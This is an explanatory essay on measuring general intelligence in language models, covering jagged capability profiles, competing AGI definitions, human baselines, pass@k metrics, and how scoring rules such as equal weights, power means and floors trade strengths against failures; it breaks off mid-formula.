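# How to weigh superhuman abilities against specific failures when judging general intelligence in language models

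## What is being weighed, and against which human standard?

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Further training turns it into a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. By late 2026, researchers credit such models with contributing to new mathematics, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites that result on the same page as a picture of coffee mugs. When asked how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them, several models from different companies fail to give the correct answer, four.

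Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Definitions differ on how wide that range is and how well a machine must perform. Judging how close a model has come requires deciding how much its success at mathematics should count for it and its failure with the mugs against it. That depends on what general intelligence means, which people the model is compared with, and the conditions they work under.

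### Jaggedness

Researchers call this mixture of strengths and failures jaggedness. More precisely, jaggedness is how much a system's pattern of strong and weak abilities differs from the human pattern. A system that reached half the human level at everything would be weak but not jagged. The same is true of a system that is weak in the same areas as humans.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that natural selection has had many millions of years to improve seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and overlook how complex they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard to people, but it may be easier to reproduce. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that this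 pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, predicts anything. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on.

The word "jagged" dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after a field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a model that answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole's note on the history of the expression, *Phrase* (2026), reproduces the exchange that followed. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed to it within three minutes, and Karpathy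 conceded that he might have come across it before.

Miscounting mugs fits Moravec's pattern because it is a visual task, but the 9.11 error does not, since computers have always been good at comparing decimals. Karpathy instead contrasted models with people by how their abilities correlate. The Indian Express quoted him in April 2026 as saying that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar point in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), writing that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in language models. Examiners of people rely on that correlation when they test a sample of skills and infer the rest, and the same inference is much weaker for a model.

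AI systems are uneven across broad abilities in a fairly regular way. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a group of AI systems and finds that they rank in largely the same order in each system. Semantic memory (stored facts and meanings), language and social cognition rank among the strongest, and action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence among the weakest.

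Failures within a single ability are harder to foresee. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes them as local and opaque, in that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. When Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk. An ability profile, which lists a system's scores on several abilities without adding them up, shows the unevenness between abilities, but each score is an average that can hide errors of this kind. Researchers have also described other forms of jaggedness, such as accuracy that collapses once a problem passes a certain complexity. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), which collects several of these, describes systematic work on jaggedness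 as still at an early stage.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. The paper scores AI on ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on human ability tests. Under this definition, every ability on the list is relevant, including basic ones such as remembering yesterday's conversation. The standard is one well-educated adult, not the combined expertise of all educated people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

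OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses a different standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Speed and low cost matter under this standard because employers pay for them. A failure matters according to how much it affects that work, so a model that miscounts steaming mugs is penalized little unless someone's job depends on such pictures. Because the standard requires only "most" such work, a system could fail at two fifths of it and still qualify. The "highly autonomous" requirement is stricter and would seem to exclude a model whose every result a person has to check. OpenAI has since moved away from the idea somewhat. The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

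Neither meaning depends on how a system acquired its skills. By contrast, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The measure must account for the scope of tasks, how difficult it is to generalise to them from what the system has already met, and how much built-in knowledge and experience the system needed. Chollet rejects skill alone as a measure because developers can give a system as much skill as they like with unlimited data or built-in knowledge.

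Chollet uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program becomes strong in a different way, so its strength is not evidence that it could learn other things. Chollet concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if it consists of acquiring skills across a broad range. An examiner therefore has to discount the advantage of memorised knowledge. In the April report in The Indian Express, he applied the argument to language models, saying that they have "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence.

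*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, takes the opposing view that performance and capabilities are what matter, whatever process produces them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), reports a related argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. Agüera y Arcas holds that predicting the next word is a special task because it demands considerable knowledge of the world, and that a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of things. On his account, the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Musser takes this to imply that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. In the same article, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, sides more with Chollet and says that a truly intelligent system should not need to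 consume the entire Internet.

The three meanings can lead to very different judgments of the same model. Consider a hypothetical model, X, that matches an educated adult on nine out of ten broad abilities but keeps no new information after a session ends. Without supervision, it does better than people at work that earns 60% of all wages. It needs 5,000 rounds of an unfamiliar game to play as well as a person does after 10.

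| Meaning of general intelligence | What decides the matter | Verdict on X |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an educated adult across cognitive abilities | Nine abilities of ten, with no long-term memory storage | Close |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | 60% of work, by wages | Reached |
| Learning new skills efficiently | 500 times as much practice as a person | Far off |

Suppose engineers now give X a working long-term memory and change nothing else. X then matches the educated adult, which settles the question under that meaning of general intelligence. The other two verdicts don't change. The economic verdict was already favourable, and the verdict on learning stays the same for as long as X needs its 5,000 rounds.

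### Which people, and with which tools

"Human level" also needs a human baseline, the performance against which the model is compared. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They should do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The paper requires this level of schooling because real situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and hone through formal education.

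*Defining AI Agents* describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues (2023) that compares systems with skilled adults instead. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. Most adults cannot translate a page of Finnish, but the median skilled adult at that task is a working translator, so a mediocre translation program is far above the average person and may still fall short of "competent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to the scheme's division of systems into narrow and general, and propose five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

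No human meets the standard of matching the best person in every field, since the best chess player and the best surgeon are different people. Even being at least average at everything is a hard standard, because people's abilities are uneven too. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities, a figure chosen only for illustration, the share would be one in eleven, and requiring a model to reach the median on all ten would hold it to a standard that most adults fail. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly concede that a score of 100% on their own measure represents a person who has mastered every tested dimension, which is more than having a college degree.

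Human baselines, too, often come from only a few people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of a set of visual tasks, against a mean of 96.1% for three people. With a gap this wide, three people may be enough to show that humans are much better at these tasks, but they are too few to show how adults in general would score or how much adults differ. On one of the counting tasks, the three averaged four correct answers out of five.

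Tools can change whether a model or a person does better on a task. When multiplying two six-digit numbers, a model working alone may well beat a person who has no paper, but lose to the same person with a calculator. If the model has a calculator too, both will get the same answer, but the model will be much faster. Models often work inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and runs its actions. Kelly and colleagues leave the harness out and use single-turn questions, so that the results reflect the model itself. That is the right choice for judging a model's abilities, but a test of which jobs a system could take over should include the harness and let the people in the comparison use their usual tools.

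Even when a person and a language model take a test under the same conditions, their preparation may differ. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that IQ tests and bar examinations rest on the unstated assumption that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. A high score may predict success for a person because that assumption holds, but it may not do so for a language model.

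### One try, several tries, every try

The last choice is how many attempts to allow. Evaluators write pass@1 for the chance of success on one try, pass@k for the chance of success on at least one of k tries, and pass^k for the chance of success on all k. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For a model that is right 90% of the time and has four tries:

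- pass@1 = 90%
- pass@4 = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%
- pass^4 = 0.9⁴ = 65.6%

Kelly and colleagues treat pass@k as a measure of the ceiling, the best a model can do, and pass^k as a measure of the floor, what it does every time. ("Floor" can also mean the weakest ability in a profile.) Pass@1 does not capture the gap between them. A second model that always answers the same nine of ten questions correctly and always misses the tenth would also have a pass@1 of 90%, but its pass@4 and pass^4 would be 90% too. More tries would never help it with the tenth question, whereas the first model can answer every question in the test but isn't reliable on any of them.

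People make mistakes too, so requiring a model to succeed on all k attempts (pass^k) may demand more than human performance. *An Exam for Active Observers* reports a human mean of 96.1%. If people got each item right with that probability and their mistakes were random, they would get an item right four times in a row only about 85% of the time. An employer may need better than that, but showing that a model falls below people on pass^k requires results from people who have taken the test k times.

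### The strengths and failures at issue

Five terms recur in arguments about how to weigh a model's abilities.

- *Speed* is how quickly a system performs simple cognitive tasks, such as reading a passage with comprehension or comparing two numbers.
- *Memorised knowledge* is what a model took in during training and can reproduce without looking it up.
- *Long context* means a large context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time; it differs from long-term memory storage, which keeps new information from experience after the session in which the system learned it.
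- A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact.
- A *planning error* is a fault in a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal, for instance a missing step or a step that the situation does not allow.

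## How do published scores divide the weight?

Hendrycks and colleagues turned their definition of AGI into a score out of 100, where 100 means AGI. Speed, memorised knowledge, hallucination and planning each have a fixed number of points. Long context has no points of its own and helps mainly with reading long documents.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on factor analysis. Psychologists give many tests to many people, see which scores rise and fall together, and treat each cluster as a sign of a shared ability. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as inductive reasoning, form the lowest of the theory's three levels. About sixteen broad abilities are above them, and a general factor called g, which reflects the correlation between people's abilities, is at the top.

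Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the middle level into ten abilities, gave each one 10 points, and divided those points into smaller amounts.

| Ability | How the 10 points divide | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture: 2 each | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3, letters 1 | 6 | 10 |
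| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus: 2 each | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4, deduction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Visual 4, textual 2, auditory 2, cross-modal 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucination 4 | 4 | 4 |
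| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple skills: 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scores are human judgments, not the output of an automatic test. The paper describes tasks and sets pass marks for many of them, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders may reach different totals. Their website lists the same two models, so their 57 is a score for a system released in 2025.

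GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all (4 for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing and 2 for working memory that involves images or several senses). Of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked, only one was in knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics. The rest were in long-term memory storage (10), speed (7), working memory (6), retrieval (6), visual processing (6), auditory processing (4) and reasoning (3). A later model could be far better at mathematics than GPT-5 without gaining any points for it.

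### What planning and hallucination are worth

Planning earns 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse quickly or counting the letters in a word. To get it, a model must score at least 90% on each of two tests, one on everyday plans such as trips and one on stacking blocks. GPT-5 got the point. Fast reading, fast writing and fast arithmetic also earn 1 point each, so together they count three times as much as planning. Even GPT-4 got all three. A system that could not plan at all would lose only one point directly, though it would probably lose others on other tasks that involve planning.

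Avoiding hallucination is worth 4 points. To earn them, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions, which it answers without searching. There is no partial credit, so cutting the rate from 60% to 6% would earn nothing, while cutting it from 6% to 4% would earn all 4 points. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 passed. A low hallucination rate is also one of the conditions for the 1 point for reading long documents. Speed is worth 10 points, twice as much as planning and avoiding hallucination together.

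The paper explains some of these smaller weights. Induction has 4 points because examiners set the same kind of puzzle in words and in pictures, for 2 points each. Visual working memory has 4 partly because the reading and hearing tests already cover some of the other kinds of working memory. The paper gives no such reason for planning's single point.

### Where credit stops

A model gets no extra credit for exceeding the standard for full marks. In science, it earns both points with top grades in two of three Advanced Placement subjects (physics, chemistry and biology), and a third adds nothing. American secondary-school pupils take these exams for university-level courses. In induction, a model at the 90th percentile of people gets full marks. A model gets each of the ten speed points by matching the average well-educated adult, and one that reads a thousand times faster gets the same point.

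These limits follow from the definition, under which a system only has to match one well-educated adult. They also restrict compensation, where a high score on one ability offsets a low score on another. Below a total of 100, a point for musical judgment can replace a point for memory. But a system can only reach 100 by earning full marks on every ability, so extra skill in mathematics can't make up for a low score elsewhere.

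A system with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would still score 90 out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Because the total could therefore mislead, they say evaluators should report the whole ability profile alongside it. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with adding the parts up. Other aggregation rules, such as power means, can penalise a gap more heavily than a sum does.

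### Why equal weights?

In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other tests well, which would be a reason to give reasoning more than 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the same is necessarily true of AI systems. Research on human abilities supports their list of abilities, but they chose the weights themselves. They made the weights equal because they are agnostic about which abilities matter most and want to reward breadth, and they say that other weightings could be reasonable.

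Under equal weighting, an ability's share of the score also depends on how finely one divides the list. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has one broad ability for processing speed and another for reaction and decision speed, and Hendrycks and colleagues merge them. If they had kept the two separate with equal weights, speed would have had two shares out of eleven, or about 18 points. They did split memory into storage and retrieval, worth 20 points together, whereas *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes these as parts of a single broad ability.

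Reynolds objects to equal weights because some failures do more damage than others. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds would therefore take the weights mainly from g-loadings, which measure how strongly each ability is related to the general factor across people:

w = λg + (1 − λ)s

Here g is an ability's share of all the g-loadings, s is its share of a second set of weights that reflects how far other abilities depend on it, and λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Reynolds offers one illustrative set of weights:

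- reasoning: 14
- general knowledge and mathematics: 13 each
- working memory, and reading and writing: 12 each
- visual and auditory processing: 8 each
- long-term memory storage and retrieval: 7 each
- speed: 6

With these weights, GPT-5's published profile scores about 64 instead of 57, and GPT-4's about 30 instead of 27. But long-term memory storage counts for less than before, and less than hearing. The system with full marks on everything except storage rises from 90 to 93, even though Reynolds's main argument against equal weights was that this system can't retain anything.

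G-loadings are hard to use for this purpose because they come from differences between people, and nearly all healthy adults can form lasting memories. A low loading means that having a somewhat better memory than other people only weakly predicts one's other abilities. It does not show what would happen to someone with no memory at all. Also, if Karpathy and Mitchell are right that skills correlate much less in language models than in people, loadings measured in people may not apply to models even for ordinary differences.

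Reynolds acknowledges that human loadings are a stand-in and proposes replacing them by weakening one ability at a time in an AI system and measuring the damage to the others. The paper reports no such experiments. It also proposes a separate measure of lasting memory, which addresses the original complaint better than the weights do. Examiners would teach a system new items and test it in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days.

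GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's distance from 100 depends heavily on the weights. If each ability could be worth anything from 5 to 15 points, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 43.5 to 70.5.

### Measuring the spread and the floor

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure unevenness itself. For each task they calculate a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the human average:

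z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

They then limit z to the range from −3 to 3. They concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. If human scores follow a normal distribution, a person at 3 does better than about 99.9% of people. Without a limit, a task at which machines vastly outperform people would outweigh all the others. The limit also applies at the bottom, so a model that can't do a task at all scores no lower than −3 on it.

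The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's limited z-scores across all tasks, so it is 0 for a model with the same z-score on every task. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with two Gemini models and two tests, AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles).

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 | (14.25 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.29 |
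| Visual reasoning | (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02 | (75 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell because visual reasoning improved by 1.49 standard deviations and mathematics by only 0.30. Morris and colleagues take this to mean that Gemini became smoother in their simplified example, but they do not endorse the two tests as the right ones. Two tests cannot show whether Gemini became smoother overall, because they leave out memory, planning and hallucination, and scores on a different pair might have moved apart.

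Even for mathematics and visual reasoning, the figures partly reflect the tests. AIME has 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score is 2.50, while a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47. Once a model is near the top in mathematics, further progress can barely raise its score, while progress on the visual puzzles narrows the gap between the two scores.

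The human baselines also differ, since the mathematics figures compare Gemini with experts and the visual ones compare it with people in general. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The index would still fall from the older model to the newer one, but it would start much higher, at 2.01, and end at 1.26.

Morris and colleagues judge how far a system has come towards AGI by its floor, the level it reaches across its whole profile, rather than by the mean or the index. The hypothetical model X from the previous section, which lacked only long-term memory storage, illustrates the difference. Suppose X has full marks on the other nine abilities in the ten-ability score, with a z-score of 0 on each of them and −3 on memory storage. Then suppose engineers make it superhuman at all nine, with z-scores at the limit of 3.

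| Measure | X | X, superhuman at nine abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-ability score, equal weights | 90 | 90 |
| Ten-ability score, Reynolds's weights | 93 | 93 |
| Mean z-score | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| Jaggedness index | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Floor (lowest z-score) | −3 | −3 |

Only the mean z-score lets superhuman strengths make up for the missing memory. The jaggedness index doubles even though X has not become worse at anything, so a high index does not by itself count against a model. The floor stays the same until someone fixes the memory.

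A floor needs no weights, but the result depends heavily on which tasks are included, because adding a single task that a model fails can determine its level. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of cognitive abilities, lists of practical skills, and lists of the tasks people actually use models for, and they leave the choice to whoever does the assessment. Lists of practical skills can be very long (one occupational database they mention has about 14,000), and a longer list is more likely to include something a model cannot do.

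They also point out that the floor can be a poor guide to a system's effects. A very jagged system with the right strengths might transform parts of society long before its floor reached the human level. But they think a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much impact, however good it is at mathematics.

### Profiles without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, has no total score. It proposes ten faculties, which only partly overlap with the ten abilities above. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. For each faculty, evaluators would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms. That percentage cannot exceed 100,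 so here too the score stops rising once a system outperforms everyone.

The paper treats the resulting profile much like a floor. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten probably does well in many. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the human sample, but the paper recommends further checks before drawing conclusions from that result.

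Speed is not one of the ten faculties. The authors consider it only partly cognitive, since it also depends on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring it separately on every kind of task. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of their score. Both groups started from research on human abilities but treated speed differently, so that research does not settle how much speed should count.

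Planning is more prominent, as one of three named parts of executive functions, alongside inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Its weight would depend on the choice of tests. The simplest method the paper mentions combines the results of all the tasks within a faculty. If evaluators used ten planning tasks and five for each of the other two parts, and averaged them all, planning would make up half of the score for executive functions. The paper also suggests a statistical model that estimates ability from the pattern of answers, but does not commit to either method.

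The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the authors say that existing tests do not cover attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition well enough to produce real ones. They chose the ten faculties from research on human cognition. They claim that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. This is a hypothesis, and they say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice.

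## Can a strength make up for a weakness?

The total that Hendrycks and colleagues use allows compensation between abilities, and the floor that Morris and colleagues use allows none. A formula called the power mean covers both rules and everything between them. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much compensation the total allows.

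- p = 1 gives the ordinary average.
- p = 0 gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. (The formula itself breaks down at 0, but it approaches this value as p approaches 0.)
- p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s₁, 1/s₂ and so on.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

Take two models with two abilities each. One is uneven, with scores of 90 and 10, and the other has 40 on both.

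| Rule | Uneven model (90 and 10) | Even model (40 and 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 50 | 40 |
| p = ½ | 40 | 40 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 30 | 40 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 18 | 40 |
| Lowest score (p → −∞) | 10 | 40 |

The even model gets 40 every time, because the rule only matters when scores differ. The uneven model scores higher than that when p is above ½ and lower when p is below ½.

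The geometric mean still allows a lot of compensation, since doubling one score makes up for halving the other. If scores could go above 100, a model that scored 10 on one ability could reach a geometric mean of 100 by scoring 1,000 on the other. Its harmonic mean would stay below 20 however high the other score went. How much a superhuman ability can make up for a weakness therefore depends on both the choice of p and whether scores have an upper limit.

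### Averaging over the rules

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies power means to the ten-ability profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati objects to the plain average because abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting memory. Strengths elsewhere should therefore not make a system look general if it fails completely at one of these abilities.

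Fourati finds the harmonic mean too harsh and the average too lenient, so takes the mean of M over every p from −1 to 1. This coherence score is 24 for GPT-5, whose average is 58 in the paper, and 7 for GPT-4, whose average is 27. (GPT-5's ten scores in the previous section add up to 57, and the calculations below use those.) Both models are much further from 100 on the coherence score than on the average, but the relative progress between them is larger. GPT-5's coherence score is more than three times GPT-4's, while its average is about twice GPT-4's.

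The coherence score has a problem with zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 for long-term memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric mean 0 however good the other nine scores are. At negative values of p, the formula would divide by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with a very small number, and the published results fit a value of 0.0001%. GPT-5's geometric mean is then

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30 × 0.0001)^(1/10) ≈ 15

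If the last factor is 1 instead of 0.0001, the result is 39. The coherence score also changes, though less.

| Value used in place of 0% | Geometric mean of GPT-5's profile | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 15 | 23 |
| 1% | 39 | 36 |
| 10% | 49 | 48 |

Making the number even smaller has little further effect, and the coherence score settles at about 22. Making it larger can change the score much more. Fourati suggests thinking of the number as the smallest competence a test can detect. Hendrycks and colleagues score each ability in whole points out of ten, so the smallest score above zero that they can record is 10%. Setting the number to 10% would give GPT-5 a coherence score of 48, twice the published figure.

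The range of p is also a choice. With the 0.0001% value, averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 raises GPT-5's average to about 45, because its score is close to zero at every negative p.

Fourati also simulates a system identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage. Its plain average would be 60%, three points higher than GPT-5's, while its coherence score would rise from 23% to about 54%. A large increase is defensible, since a system that starts to remember things may become much more useful. But most of the increase comes while memory is still poor. A memory storage score of 1% would already raise the coherence score to 36%.

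A score of zero does not always mean that an ability is absent. When Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70 to 19 because it failed the test of adaptation, which is worth one point in ten. Its zero for avoiding hallucination only means that it missed the pass mark. Multiplying scores together makes sense only if the tests can distinguish a poor performance from none at all.

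Fourati cites results from two harder tests as evidence for the measure. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that tests reasoning about unfamiliar problems, GPT-5 solved about 10% at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 Pro about 18%. Both results are closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24 than to its average of 58. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems in language, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to its coherence score of 7.

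This agreement is weak evidence. The share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and easier puzzles could have brought GPT-5's score closer to 58. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose quickly, from 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in Fourati's table of 17 benchmarks. From that table, Fourati calculates a coherence score of 67 for Gemini 3 Pro, more than twice its ARC-AGI-2 score and close to its plain average of 72.

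The 17 benchmarks do give a cleaner illustration of what the choice of rule can do, since none of the scores is zero.

| Model | Average of 17 benchmarks | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last under both the average and the geometric mean, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap places. GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of finding things on a computer screen, compared with 36.2% for Claude. That low score lowers GPT-5.1's average only slightly but greatly lowers its geometric mean.

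Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the whole curve of M against p. That avoids choosing one p, but the left half of the curve still depends on what replaces the zeros. The case for a low p also depends on whether weak abilities really hold back strong ones, which has to be determined from how systems perform, not from a formula.

### Do abilities rise and fall together?

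The choice of rule would matter less for people, because their abilities are correlated, which makes most people's scores more even. Fourati cites this correlation in support of a strict rule, but it doesn't show that a person with one serious weakness can't compensate for it.

Factor analysis also measures how strong the pattern is, by calculating how much of the variance in test scores a single factor explains. With ten tests, one factor could explain only about 10% if the scores were unrelated, but would explain 100% if they were perfectly correlated. In people, the general factor typically explains 40 to 50%, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

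Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in language models that was stronger than the one seen in people. Across 591 models, it explained 66% of the variance in individual test scores. It explained 94% of the variance in total scores, compared with a figure in the mid to high 80s in people.

Newer studies find the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a figure of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Its correlations between pairs of benchmarks average 0.82 and range from 0.42 to 0.96. The three percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different tests and methods. Nineteen models is also a small sample.

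For three reasons, these results may not actually contradict Karpathy and Mitchell, who say that skills are much less correlated in models than in people.

One possible reason for a strong general factor is that the tests are alike. Ilić and Gignac think this probably inflated their 66% figure. They declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because such intelligence would have to show up in both verbal and spatial tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise treats its strong factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

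The models also differ enormously in size and age. Newer models trained with more computing power tend to beat older ones on every benchmark, so a sample that mixes the two will show strong correlations between benchmark scores. Those correlations may not hold among the current leading models. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age, but the correlation is very weak among ten-year-olds.

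A correlation reflects only differences between models. If every model scores 0 on a test of memory storage, the scores don't vary, so the test cannot correlate with anything or weaken the general factor. Factor analysis therefore cannot detect a weakness that all models share, however far it puts them behind people, and models can have a very strong general factor and still be very jagged.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, goes a step further and uses one number for each model. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, with the method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

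expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer fits all the capability and difficulty values at once to models' actual scores. As long as enough models have taken several of the benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same test. This helps in comparing models from different years, since older benchmarks become too easy for newer models.

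Strengths make up for weaknesses in this index, even though nobody sets its weights by hand. A model that does surprisingly well on a hard mathematics benchmark and badly on an easier visual one gets a value between those the two results would suggest separately. The method assumes that one number describes a model well enough, which is reasonable for ordering models because the general factor is strong. The scale comes from how models and benchmarks compare with each other. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own an abstract number and converts it into expected benchmark scores to make it meaningful.

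### When weights hardly matter

In 1938, the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that when examiners combine many positively correlated test scores, almost any two sets of positive weights produce nearly the same ranking.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose there are n scores on a common scale, and every pair has the same correlation r. Compare a total that weights them equally with one that uses some other weights adding up to 1, and let W be the sum of those weights squared. The correlation between the two totals is

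√[(r + (1 − r)/n) / (r + (1 − r)W)]

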